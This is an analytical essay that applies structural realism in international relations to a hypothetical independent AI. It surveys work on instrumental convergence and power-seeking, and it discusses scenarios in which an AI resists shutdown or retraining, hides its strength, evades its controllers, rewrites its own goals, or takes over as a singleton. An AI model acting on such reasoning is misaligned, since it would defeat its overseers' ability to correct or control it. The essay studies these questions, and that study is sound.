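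Jack Donnelly questioned the choice between anarchy and hierarchy in 2009 because actors can have higher and lower ranks without anyone ruling them all. In *Structural Theory* (2023), he makes the more basic criticism that Waltz treats the system as an environment that constrains units from outside, when units are partly what they are because of their place in it. A person can be a bishop, for example, only if there is a church. Waltz would take the AI as given and ask what pressures it faced. A researcher following Donnelly would also ask what position it held, since an AI that ran a canal for an international commission might behave very differently from an equally powerful one that states treated as an outlaw.

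### An AI inside other states' territory

Suppose an AI has data centres in Norway, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and could survive losing any two of them. It also runs the electricity grid in all four countries.

The location of an AI's hardware would not by itself change the principle of separation. Microsoft has data centres in many countries, all subject to local law. If Norwegian police can enter the AI's site and a Norwegian court can have the AI switched off, the AI is still under Norway's authority.

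Norway might give up its authority over the site, either by treaty or because it could no longer enforce its laws there. The AI would then have exclusive territory, like a very small country. This would be unusual, but the modern principle would still hold, because Norway's authority would end at the fence, where the AI's would begin.

Authority would overlap if Norway and the AI both had rights over the same people and neither could overrule the other. For example, the Norwegian parliament might set the price of electricity while the AI decided who received it in a shortage. If the AI cut off a family's heating in Oslo, the family could not appeal to a Norwegian court. People in medieval Flanders were similarly subject to two authorities, their count and the king of France.

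This kind of overlap would make it harder to say who was balancing against whom. If Norwegian factories could not run without the AI, it would be unclear whether their output added to Norway's power or to the AI's. A Chinese attack on the site near Oslo would also be an attack on a NATO member. If Norway tried to shut down the site, it might be enforcing its laws or starting a war, and it would risk cutting off its own electricity. Like the French government in 1547, Norway would have trouble separating domestic from foreign affairs.

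The comparison with the Middle Ages has limits. Medieval Europeans shared laws, customs and a religion that made overlapping authority seem legitimate. Norwegians, by contrast, might regard the AI's powers as an occupation and end them as soon as they could. Four exceptions would also leave most of the world divided into exclusive territories. The European Union already shares authority with its members, and this has not changed the separation between Brazil and Argentina. Because the great powers define the structure, the effect on it would be much greater if the AI's authority overlapped with that of the United States and China.

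Ruggie thought Waltz could explain how a system reproduces itself but not how it turns into a different one. He suggested that one cause of such change is what Durkheim called dynamic density, meaning the quantity, speed and variety of dealings within a society. AI would probably increase all three, even if companies and governments still controlled it. Authority could therefore begin to overlap before any AI became independent. But Ruggie was careful about predicting such change, and in 1980 he had tentatively concluded that denser dealings had altered the rights of states without overturning the principle behind them.

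### One AI in command of the rest

If the AI in the earlier example grew from 6 units of power to 20, the United States and China, with 18 between them, could no longer match it even by combining. If the AI then came to command them both, anarchy would end.

Hierarchy would begin when the AI gave orders and the other powers normally obeyed them as orders, and structural realism would then no longer apply. Superior power alone would not create hierarchy, since a dominant AI might threaten other powers while each still decided for itself how to respond.

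Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, considers this possibility from a military point of view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can solve all major global coordination problems, which could in principle be a government. Zweibelson observes that no empire, ideology or ruler has ever become one, and attributes this mainly to the limits of human intelligence, so a much more intelligent AI might succeed.

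The paradox in Zweibelson's title is that a singleton could either end war or cause a catastrophic one between people who have a working singleton and people still trying to build their own. But if a rival is still free to build a competing system and fight for it, there is no single authority yet. The war would therefore take place under anarchy, and structural realism gives a reason to expect it, since states have most reason to resist when another power seems about to dominate them. The theory would stop applying only in the peace that followed.

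Waltz contrasts this resistance with domestic elections. Politicians may first unite against the leading candidate, but once that candidate looks certain to win, they rush to offer support in the hope of being rewarded. Realists call this bandwagoning. States may also follow a rising power for a time, but Waltz expects them to turn against it when it seems able to rule them, because no constitution protects those who lose. He thought this was why no power had ever turned the modern state system into a hierarchy.

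An AI might avoid this resistance by concealing its strength until it was too late to respond, or by offering such good terms that states joined it willingly, especially if they trusted it to treat the losers well. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, willing submission or gradual dependence is a more likely route than conquest, since the major nuclear powers could still do enormous damage. Zweibelson does not explain how an AI would get from its creation to full control, and calls for more research on that transition. A world with several powerful AIs might never come under the full control of one.

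Waltz also argued against deliberately setting up a central authority. To manage the world, it would need the means to control and protect states, and it could get those means only from the states. The more powerful it became, the harder they would compete to control it. An independent AI would partly avoid this problem, because it would have its own resources and no state could take it over. But if governments knew that an AI would eventually have the final say, they might compete earlier, to determine its goals before it became independent.

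### Predictions of a larger break

Lucas Kello, a scholar of cyber conflict, proposed three orders of technological revolution in *The Virtual Weapon and International Order* (2017). Ryan Ratcliffe, a US Marine Corps officer, applies them to AI in the *Marine Corps Gazette* (2023). A third-order revolution disturbs the existing system, usually by changing the material components of power, as autonomous weapons might. A second-order revolution changes the principles of international order, which could happen if cheap AI surveillance helped authoritarian government spread. In a first-order revolution, states cease to be the main units, and Ratcliffe suggests that the corporations that develop AI could replace them.

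In Kello's scheme, an AI that only shifted the balance of power would belong in the third order, and one that ruled the world would belong in the first. The scheme is less helpful if an AI became a major unit alongside the United States and China, in which case states would still be important but would no longer be the only major units.

The scheme also sorts revolutions by their results, so it does not explain their causes. Ratcliffe gives part of an explanation for companies. He would watch for the leading AI firms pulling further ahead of their competitors, companies taking over more of the work of government, and a formal agreement that let a company exercise some sovereign powers, as the East India Company once did. A government could make a similar agreement with an AI, but the AI would then be performing tasks of a state and would come close to being a like unit.

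Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie argued in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, November 2024) that if AIs became independent political, diplomatic and military entities, a new disequilibrium would replace the old balance of power. They reasoned partly that order among states has lasted because the states were in some sense equals, so a world of severe asymmetry would be less predictable.

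If the claim that balancing requires equality refers to equality of power, the early Cold War is evidence against it. In 1945 the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods and had the only atomic bombs. The Soviet Union responded by building up its own power, as Waltz would expect, and a balance followed. If the claim refers to equality of legal status, it is closer to Ruggie's, but it would still need an explanation of why a lack of recognition would prevent balancing. The United States did not formally recognise the People's Republic of China until 1979, several years after the two had begun cooperating against the Soviet Union.

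Their claim is more convincing if an AI could grow faster than states could respond. Suppose it starts with 3 units of power and doubles every six months, while the United States and China stay at a combined 18. It would overtake them in about sixteen months. If the two governments spent the first year competing for its support, they would have little time left to combine against it. Balancing could then fail even though states behaved as Waltz expects. But nobody knows how fast an independent AI's power would grow, and the AI would probably need new chip factories and power stations, which take years to build.

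## Whether an AI would seek its own survival

Waltz expects balancing only among units that wish to survive. An independent AI without that wish would not balance against the United States and China, though they might balance against it. Several writers on AI think machines would want to survive, for almost the same reasons Waltz gives for states.

### One argument about states and machines

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz assumes that states seek to ensure their survival, because survival is a prerequisite for any goal except bringing about their own disappearance. A government may want to spread its religion, enrich its people or live in peace, but it can do none of these once a neighbour has annexed the country. Waltz accepts that states also act for reasons other than survival, that some may consistently value something else more, and that none acts with perfect knowledge.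 It is enough for his theory if some units prefer survival to other goals and pursue it fairly efficiently, partly because units that neglect it tend to disappear.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro reasoned similarly about AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as did Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and *Superintelligence* (2014). A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it while switched off, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if nobody gave it a wish to live. The same goes for an AI that wants to cure a disease or calculate digits of pi. These cases illustrate instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

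In both arguments, the unit's ultimate goals are unknown, but it has to exist to work towards most goals it might have. The conclusion is that most units will try to protect themselves, even if they have no love of life or power.

The two claims rest on different evidence. Waltz could look at centuries of states, nearly all of them governed by people who wanted their country to continue. Omohundro and Bostrom had no independent AIs to observe, so their conclusion depends on a claim about the whole range of goals an AI might have. Exceptions also matter much less to Waltz's theory than they would if there were only one AI, because if two European states did not mind disappearing, the others would still form balances.

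Bostrom also draws the much stronger conclusion that a superintelligent AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate people who might threaten it. Waltz, by contrast, holds that states all want to survive but may otherwise want anything from conquering the world to being left alone.

Some scholars doubt the assumption even for states. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, argues that the primacy of survival in Mearsheimer's theory is either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions, depending on the interpretation. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, disputes that states pursue security. He observes that a state can survive with many different policies, but surviving as a great power is hard. By that reasoning, an AI that wanted only to survive might settle for being a minor power.

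### Counting the goals that staying on would serve

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument about AI into a theorem. For example, suppose an AI can shut itself down for good, or keep running and spend its time either calculating digits of pi or growing wheat. There are six ways to rank these three outcomes. Shutdown comes first in two of them, and an activity that requires the AI to keep running comes first in the other four.

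If an AI could either shut down or keep running and do one of nine activities, and each of these ten outcomes were equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it would prefer to keep running would be nine in ten. It would not need to fear death to have this preference, because nine of the ten outcomes require it to stay on.

Turner and colleagues model an environment as a finite set of situations, each with a numerical reward, and actions that lead from one situation to another. They then rearrange the rewards among the situations in every possible way. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, avoiding shutdown is the better choice under at least as many rearrangements as shutting down is, whatever the original rewards.

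"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a situation as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down gets one draw, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two situations gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With nine situations, the average rises to 9/10. Avoiding shutdown therefore counts as seeking power.

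They also apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most sets of rewards therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

The theorem covers only agents that choose perfectly in a finite environment that they can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the approach to agents that learn from experience or choose less than perfectly. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the original result, Turner called it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to give AI the goals its developers intend. Turner's objection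 was that it treated rewards unrealistically. Developers use rewards in training to adjust an AI's behaviour, and the trained AI need not want rewards or try to maximize them.

### Whether useful means lead to actual pursuit

Gallow (2024) argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an AI won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Self-protection also uses resources. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might calculate fewer overall if it diverted half its electricity to armed drones, even if the drones made it safer.

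Gallow also works out what an AI would do if its desires were a random draw from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, so it has only an even chance of choosing to stay on. With three or more acts, it leans towards those with predictable results. This might even favour shutdown, since a world with a powerful new AI could be harder to predict.

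These results seem to contradict the theorem because they concern an AI that makes only one decision. When Gallow adds later decisions, he too finds that the AI is more likely to keep its options open, but he argues that this is not the same as protecting its life. For example, an AI might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game with the AI alive, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of destruction. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more choices, an AI with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

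The example works only because the safe option ends the game, whereas survival normally lets an agent keep making decisions. But a small country sometimes faces a similar choice between accepting a stronger neighbour's rule, which is safe but leaves it few decisions of its own, and fighting for independence at the risk of destruction. An AI in that position might fight if it valued keeping its options open.

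*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) offers a more general argument in response to Gallow and an earlier paper by David Thorstad. Tarsney compares positions by the results an agent could bring about from each, including gambles between outcomes. A position that offers everything another does, and more, gives the agent more power, and an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. With a little idealization, survival gives an AI more power than destruction. A surviving AI could get the same result as destruction by choosing to do nothing, and it could also bring about other results.

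The simplifying assumption that an idle AI and a destroyed AI lead to the same results is doubtful in a war. Suppose two governments will bombard a region for as long as the AI there keeps running, even if it does nothing. An AI that cared about the region's people might then prefer destruction. It might also prefer destruction if an enemy could capture it and use it for a cause it opposed.

Tarsney accepts that survival is usually worth having, but he denies that we can rank all of an agent's options by power when we don't know its goals. Suppose a war could end in four ways. One strategy lets the AI rule out whichever one ending it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one ending to a half, leaving each of the others at one in six.

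An AI that likes three of the four endings equally and dreads the fourth should rule out the fourth. It is then certain to get an ending it likes, whereas the other strategy would give it a five in six chance. An AI that wants only one of the endings should use the other strategy, which gives it a one in two chance of getting that ending instead of one in three. Neither strategy gives more power for every goal, so knowing that the AI wants to survive would not tell us which it would choose.

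Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative about an AI in a world where several strong actors limit each other and seeking power is risky. Structural realism describes such a world. An AI facing two nuclear-armed great powers might well want to survive, but that desire alone would not determine whether it armed, hid or made concessions.

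### Whether possible goals tell us about actual ones

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an AI might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, and that it might pursue some power without trying to disempower humanity. He would find money useful, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

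Most of Thorstad's criticism targets the claim that AIs would permanently disempower humanity, which structural realism does not require. France, for example, protects its independence without trying to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also compare AIs to nation-states, and argue that a state seeking power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

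But Thorstad also denies that we can learn what an actual AI would want by counting possible goals, and this objection applies to survival too. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once the AI enters Dreamland, it can never leave. If Dreamland had 90 states and the outside world had nine, and each were equally likely to be the AI's favourite, the AI would enter Dreamland ten times out of eleven.

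A capable AI would probably notice that the 90 states were much alike and treat them as one option. But if it judges outcomes by what they are like rather than how many there are, we can no longer infer much from shutdown being only one outcome either.

Thorstad's other example is a person who can help an old woman across the street or rob her. In theory, the person could have preferred to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes would increase the number of bad preferences the person could have had, but would hardly make the person more likely to have them. Training similarly makes some goals more likely than others. Developers who try to make an AI accept shutdown may fail, but their chance of failure does not depend simply on how many other goals exist.

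This is a good objection to treating an AI's goals as random, and neither side of the debate relies on real AIs having random goals. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Tarsney says that real AIs could turn out to have values that make them disinclined to seek power, but he worries that developers may find it hard to be sure of this before they release a system.

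The objection is weaker for an AI that has seized its independence. Such an AI must have evaded or defeated people who wanted to keep control of it, so its goals probably did not make shutdown acceptable. The same inference does not work for an AI that received its independence from a government, because the government might have chosen it for having always stood down when asked.

### What would have to survive

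Waltz assumes that states seek to survive, which Mearsheimer takes to mean that they seek to keep their sovereignty. A country can lose its sovereignty while its people and cities remain. For an AI, survival could mean keeping its independence, its goals, its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds) or the process running on its machines.

Suppose a hostile government captures the coastal AI's only site, including its data centres and drones. If the government stopped the machines and kept the weights in a vault, the AI would stop acting but could start again later, somewhat as Poland returned in 1918 after 123 years without a state of its own. If the government kept the machines running but retrained the AI, the process would continue with different goals. If it destroyed both the machines and the weights, the original goals could still survive in another AI.

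Bostrom thinks preserving its goals would be more fundamental for an AI than surviving. Software can move between machines and make exact copies of itself, so the survival of any one copy may matter little. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would rather leave the calculation to a copy than survive with a different goal.

Gallow finds some support for the idea that an AI would keep its desires, even if those desires are random. Suppose an AI will later choose between two prizes, A and B, and can first change its desires in a way that would make it choose A. It could end up with A after changing its desires, A after keeping them, or B after keeping them. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

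Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an AI to preserve its goals. They argue that rationality requires an agent to take the means only to goals it still has, so an agent that gives up a goal does not violate this requirement. Someone who loses all interest in becoming a doctor, for example, is not irrational to leave medical school. The argument is convincing for an AI that drifts into new goals, but less so for one that learns in advance that engineers will retrain it, because it still has its old goals and can see that retraining would defeat them.

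Waltz allows that some states may prefer merging with others to surviving in their existing form. East Germany did this in 1990, when its parliament voted to join West Germany. Such mergers are rare among states but could be common among AIs with the same goals.

China and the Soviet Union were both communist but fought along their border in 1969 because each also cared about its own security. Two AIs that wanted as many digits of pi as possible, no matter who calculated them, would have much less to fight about. One could hand its machines to the other and lose nothing it cared about, as long as it trusted the other to keep calculating.

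An AI whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi would value independence only as a means to that goal. It would still have reason to guard its independence from the United States and China, since neither has much interest in pi. An AI whose goal referred to itself, such as being the one that calculates the digits, would be more like a state. It would have reason to resist a takeover even by another AI whose goal was to calculate the digits.

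### Realism based on human nature

Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realist of the generation before Waltz, thought the struggle for power came from human nature. In *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946), he distinguished the desire for power from ordinary selfishness. He argued that people need only so much food, shelter and safety, but once their survival is secure they also want a higher position among others, and this desire has no limit. Waltz rejected this lust for power as a sufficient cause of war.

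Later scholars gave Morgenthau's view a biological basis. Thayer (2000), in *Bringing in Darwin*, argues that egoism and the desire to dominate are products of evolution. Johnson and Thayer (2016), in *The Evolution of Offensive Realism*, examine three behaviours that offensive realism attributes to states: self-help, the pursuit of as much power as possible, and fear of outsiders. They find that all three help animals survive and reproduce, and are common in the animal kingdom, especially among primates, including humans. They therefore suggest that states behave as offensive realism predicts because of human evolution as well as anarchy.

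These explanations are hard to separate by studying states, because people have governed every one of them. An independent AI would face the same anarchy as states without having evolved. If Waltz is right, an AI that wants to survive should arm and balance much as a state does. If states arm and balance mainly because of their leaders' evolved drives, an AI in the same position might do much less of either.

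Instrumental convergence could partly replace the evolved drives, since it gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. But those reasons depend on its goals, whereas a ruler who loves power may keep wanting more after every other goal is met. An AI whose goal was to calculate exactly a trillion digits of pi would have much less reason to protect itself once it had finished, although Bostrom notes that such a system might keep using resources to check its work. Fear of outsiders has no obvious replacement. An AI would not need to side with other AIs against humans unless they shared its goals or offered it something.

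The leaders of other powers would still have human drives. If Johnson and Thayer are right, they might fear an AI as an outsider even if it did not see them as outsiders, and their hostility could give it a reason to arm.

An AI would be an imperfect test of the two kinds of realism, because developers train language models on human writing. A model could pick up human attitudes to death, rank and strangers from that writing without having evolved. Experiments with current models have some bearing on this possibility. If an independent AI behaved like a state, it might be responding to anarchy or imitating the people whose writing it had learned from.

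The states that build AI could also influence whether it tries to survive. In *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, Tinnirello (2018) connects offensive realism with AI and the pursuit of global hegemony. He contrasts the hope that AI will serve all of humanity, which Bostrom calls the common good principle, with the strong likelihood that it will be a weapon of war. He also mentions the danger that a superintelligence might decide that humans were no longer of use or interest, but this does not establish that an AI would value its own survival.

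His concern about war does suggest one way an AI could come to seek its own survival. A government that expected attacks on its military AI would have good reason to train it to keep working under attack, resist tampering and restore itself from copies. If the AI later became independent, it might keep these behaviors. It would then protect itself much as a state does, but as a result of its training by a state rather than evolution or its own reasoning that survival would serve its goals.

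## Whether competition and socialization could act on an AI

An AI that wanted to survive would still have to choose between arming, hiding and making concessions. States face similar choices, and Waltz thought that competition and socialization lead them to choose similarly. We could infer little about an AI's conduct from his theory unless these processes also acted on the AI.

### How the two processes work

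Waltz introduces socialization in chapter 4 of *Theory of International Politics* with the example of George and Martha, the quarrelling couple in Edward Albee's play *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* Each goads the other and reacts in turn, so neither would behave the same way with someone else. Groups also shape their members, for example through ridicule, which may bring a deviant member into line or drive that member out. Either way, the remaining members behave more alike than their characters would suggest.

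Competition affects firms whether or not they approve of it. If one shop cuts its costs and lowers its prices, its rivals must find a way to match those prices or lose customers. The rivals need not understand why the shop's methods work, and its owner may have found them by luck. Mearsheimer points out how much Waltz relies on this process of selection. Waltz writes that those who follow successful practices "more often rise to the top", and the rest "fall by the wayside".

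Waltz's military example of competition in Chapter 6 is the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in peacetime. It helped Prussia defeat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and the other main continental powers and Japan soon copied it. Britain and the United States set up general staffs only in the early 1900s, after badly organised wars in South Africa and Cuba. Waltz attributes this delay to their distance from the contest. His main example of socialization is Soviet diplomacy, which became more conventional within a few years of the 1917 revolution.

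Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, notes that competition and socialization change what states do but not their identities or interests. This makes Waltz's claim easier to extend to an AI. An AI that kept its treaties only to avoid the consequences of breaking them would already be behaving as Waltz expects, whatever its ultimate goals.

### What the processes need

Waltz does not list the conditions for either process, but the Prussian case suggests several. The states that copied the general staff dealt with one another constantly, and their neighbours were strong enough to punish them for falling behind. They already had armies that a general staff could run, and they had years to change. Group pressure requires much the same conditions, except that the punishment may be contempt or exclusion, which works only on a member that wants something from the group.

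Suppose the coastal AI thinks a thousand times faster than people. If a government takes twelve hours to answer a message, the AI has the equivalent of 500 days to plan its next move. But it still gets only one answer in that time, so it can learn from the government's reactions only as fast as they come. The government would have a worse problem, because the AI could change its policy many times between two cabinet meetings. Ministers might punish the AI for something it had already stopped doing, and it would learn little from such late punishment. Speed of thought would matter less in an arms race, which is limited by how fast each side can build.

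An AI that could change itself might be better than any state at copying its rivals' successful practices. Military reformers usually have to overcome officers who prefer the old ways, but the AI could retrain itself in a week. It could also test a hundred versions of itself in simulated crises and keep the one that did best. That would give it some of the benefits of selection without anyone losing a war, although the simulations would be only as good as its understanding of its rivals. But an AI that could change itself so easily could also undo what it had learned. A government that wants to abandon a cautious policy has to persuade ministries and voters, whereas the AI might delete its caution as soon as that caution became inconvenient.

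The AI would have no use for some state practices, such as conscription, but it could copy others, such as hiding its forces and threatening retaliation. States might also copy the AI and so come to resemble it. Waltz predicts that competitors will grow alike by copying whoever is most successful. If the AI's drones kept winning because no human had to approve their moves, the United States and China would have reason to remove human approval from their own. *Instrumental succession* (2026), which predicts that people will transfer agency to AI gradually, describes a similar pressure on AI companies. When companies in several countries are building powerful systems, each has strong incentives to keep acquiring resources and improving its AI.

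Competition and socialization would have little effect on an AI far stronger than its rivals. If it were stronger than the United States and China combined, it could ignore their practices without much fear of defeat. They could still refuse to trade with it, but that would matter only as long as it needed something they had. Waltz accepts that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed, and that seems to be the case in a system where nobody can punish one of the members.

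### If states seldom die

In a market, badly run firms go bankrupt, but Waltz himself remarks that few states die. The lecture notes *Notes on Waltz* point out that selection would explain power politics if states that did not practise it ceased to exist, but this very rarely happens. Copying does not obviously explain it either. A state needs to copy a successful neighbour only if its survival depends on it, or if we assume something more about what its leaders want, an assumption Waltz hoped to avoid.

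Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that about half the states on a map of 1816 have since disappeared, many of them into a united Germany or Italy, but that state deaths became rare after 1945. One reason is a norm against conquest, which protects even weak states. Governments might not extend this norm to an AI, so an AI could face a much higher risk of elimination than a weak state does. But selection works by changing a population, so it could do little if there were only one independent AI. If states destroyed that AI, no others would be left to learn from its mistakes.

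João Resende-Santos gave copying the main role in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), a study of Argentina, Brazil and Chile. Chile had just beaten Peru and Bolivia when it hired a German officer, Emil Körner, in 1885 to help remake its army. Chile was in no danger of extinction, but it expected its defeated neighbours to want revenge and was wary of Argentina, which later turned to German methods too. Resende-Santos treats this copying as a form of internal balancing. He argues that states copy when they feel threatened, and choose the army with the best record in recent great-power wars. Brazil, for example, brought in French officers after Germany lost the First World War.

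In South America, then, fear had the effect that bankruptcy has in a market. If Resende-Santos is right, an AI that expected trouble and looked for methods that had worked for others would start behaving like a state, even if it were not close to destruction. But fear, or whatever calculation takes its place in a machine, is a trait of the unit, and an AI that did not notice or mind danger would have no reason to copy anyone.

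Cameron Thies, in *State Socialization and Structural Realism* (2010), argues that realists have neglected socialization in favour of competition. He describes socialization as bargaining over roles, in which a newcomer claims a role and the established states accept it, refuse it or press a different one on the newcomer. The United States, for example, declared itself neutral when Britain and France went to war in 1793, but the British navy then seized some 250 American merchant ships, so declaring neutrality was not enough to secure that role.

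An AI could likewise declare itself neutral between Washington and Beijing. But each government might insist that the AI was working for the other, which would make it hard for the AI to act as a neutral, whatever its intentions. This kind of socialization can work without any actor being destroyed, but the established states must be willing to offer the newcomer some role other than enemy.

### Whether states had to learn self-help

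Wendt accepts that modern states live in a self-help system, but he denies that anarchy alone produced it. States with no ruler above them can regard one another's gains as their own losses, look after themselves without minding whether others gain, or treat the group's security as a shared responsibility. The distribution of power does not determine which of these attitudes they take. The United States, for example, viewed British missiles differently from Soviet ones.

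Wendt explains where the attitudes come from by imagining two actors that meet for the first time. Both want to survive, and neither has any drive to conquer. One makes a gesture, such as laying down its arms or advancing. The other has to work out what the gesture means, partly by asking what it would have meant by the same gesture, and then responds. After many exchanges, each has a fairly stable idea of the other. If the gestures are threatening, both learn to trust nobody and rely on themselves.

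Wendt does not think we would assume an attack was coming if an alien civilization contacted us. If the aliens arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would treat them as enemies. If they sent one ship and seemed to say they came in peace, we would stay alert but probably try to reassure them in return, partly to avoid making an immediate enemy of a stranger that might be dangerous.

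States could find an AI's actions harder to interpret than another state's. When a state calls up ten thousand soldiers, its neighbours know roughly what that means because they have done it themselves. If an AI made ten thousand copies of itself, it might be preparing for war or doing routine work such as accounting. Governments that judged the AI's intentions by asking what they would have meant by such an act could easily be wrong.

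Realists reply that a peaceful gesture proves little, since the aliens could be lying or could change their minds after seeing how weak we were. Dale Copeland argued this in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (2000). A state cannot be sure what others intend now and knows even less about what they will intend in ten years, so it has reason to prepare even if nobody has done anything hostile. Wendt had partly answered this in 1992. He wrote that fatal mistakes are possible in ordinary life too, but society could not exist if people always acted on the worst case, so they go by probabilities, which depend on how others have behaved.

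Realists are right that a small chance of disaster can justify arming, but the size of that chance depends partly on what the two sides do, as Wendt argues. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new AI will attack. An unprepared country would lose 100 in an attack and a prepared one would lose 20, while preparing costs 2. The expected loss is 5 without preparation and 3 with it, so the country should prepare. But if the preparations alarm the AI and raise the chance of an attack to 20 per cent, the expected loss with preparation becomes 6, which is worse than not preparing.

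The realist worry about future intentions is more serious for an AI that can rewrite its own goals. Sweden's neighbours can learn something about its institutions from thirty years of peaceful conduct, and those institutions change slowly. An AI's good record could be weaker evidence of its future conduct, because the record might belong to a version that no longer exists.

Wendt also allows that a single aggressor can force self-help on everyone else. "One predator will best a hundred pacifists," he writes, because anarchy offers no guarantees. The damage depends on when the aggressor appears. States that already regard an attack on one as an attack on all can resist it together, while states that distrust one another will struggle to unite and may become rivals again afterwards. An AI that turned aggressive in 2026 would have found the United States and China deeply suspicious of each other.

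The source of the aggression also matters. Wendt thinks reassurance might change a predator that became one because others mistreated it. If the cause lies instead in its own makeup, its neighbours will have to keep competing until they destroy it or it changes from within. Governments facing a hostile AI would therefore need to know whether its hostility came from its training or from how they had treated it, which might be very hard to tell.

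Fiammenghi, who defends Waltz, considers the broad version of Wendt's claim trivially true, because Waltz knew that international systems are in a sense cultural and that identities change. Wendt concedes that an established self-help system rewards competition and punishes altruism, and that a realist could accept his account of its origins and still think it almost impossible to change. An AI arriving now would enter a system that is already established. But states in that system have become friends with some powers and enemies of others, and they would have no settled view of the AI at first, so its early dealings with them could matter more than structural realism implies.

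### Zombies and unidentified flying objects

Daniel Drezner's *Theories of International Politics and Zombies* (2011) applies the main theories of international relations to a non-human opponent, and is partly a satire of them. His zombies want human flesh, turn anyone they bite into a zombie, and die only if someone destroys the brain. In the chapter on realism, the zombies change world politics surprisingly little. Strong countries fend them off and weak ones suffer. Some governments use the outbreak to pursue old disputes. China, for example, might occupy Taiwan on the pretext of fighting zombies. Humans and zombies eventually reach a live-and-let-live arrangement.

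States would plausibly use a zombie outbreak to settle old scores, and they could be expected to do the same in a crisis over an AI. An arrangement with the zombies is implausible, because nobody can frighten or bribe a zombie, or teach it that restraint is in its interest. Realists can ignore a great deal about a unit, but they need it to change its behaviour when others reward or punish it. An AI that could run a power station and negotiate for chips could presumably do that.

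Sixteen years after his first-encounter example, Wendt returned to aliens in *Sovereignty and the UFO* (Wendt and Duvall, 2008). Wendt and Duvall argue that modern states depend on the assumption that only humans can rule. For thousands of years, people believed that gods and nature shared in ruling them. Wendt and Duvall ask to whom people would give their loyalty if God visibly appeared today, and whether states could survive that question being raised. Unidentified flying objects raise a similar problem because they might contain beings much more intelligent than us who make their own decisions.

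Wendt and Duvall argue that a state cannot seriously investigate whether aliens visit Earth without casting doubt on its own authority, so officials treat the subject as ridiculous. They do not claim that aliens do visit, but they complain that neither states nor scientists have made a serious effort to identify unexplained objects. In 1990 Belgium sent two F-16s after an object that radar had picked up over Brussels, and the defence minister said publicly that he could not explain it. Wendt and Duvall also think that confirmed contact, even with friendly aliens, would create enormous pressure for a world government. Waltz would more likely expect an alliance, which states could leave once the danger had passed.

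The taboo has weakened since 2008. The US Defense Department opened an office to investigate such sightings in 2022, and American sovereignty does not seem to have suffered. Governments also talk openly about AI escaping human control, but when they conclude that humans must stay in charge, they rely on the assumption that Wendt and Duvall describe. They might trade with an independent AI and still refuse to recognise it. Competition could then still act on the AI, since its rivals could outdo it. Socialization would be weaker, because governments could not threaten to exclude an AI they had already excluded.

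### Learning from human writing

An AI trained on human writing would know a great deal about states before it dealt with one, because it would have read treaties, diplomats' memoirs, histories of 1914 and probably Waltz. This is another way it would differ from Wendt's two strangers. Naeem Inayatullah and David Blaney objected in 1995 that even human societies do not meet as blank slates. E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt’s ‘Anarchy Is What States Make of It’* recounts their argument that each society brings images of itself and others from its myths, texts and traditions. Governments would also bring images of the AI, many of them from films about machines that rebel.

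Training is not socialization as Waltz describes it. In his example, George and Martha change each other, whereas developers change the AI and the people who wrote its training text do not react to it. No rival punishes the AI during training, and it has no group of equals whose approval it could win or lose. The AI could also know how states behave without behaving that way itself.

A better comparison is with countries that became independent from European empires. When India became independent in 1947, its diplomats included officials who had trained under British rule, so it could run conventional embassies from the start without having to learn how from a rival. It had inherited practices that other states had developed over centuries of dealing with one another. An AI could learn the same practices from books and behave much like a state as soon as it became independent.

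An AI that practiced conventional diplomacy would have a reason to continue if other powers rewarded it for doing so. If the AI were too strong to need their rewards, no outside pressure would maintain these habits, and it might train itself out of them.

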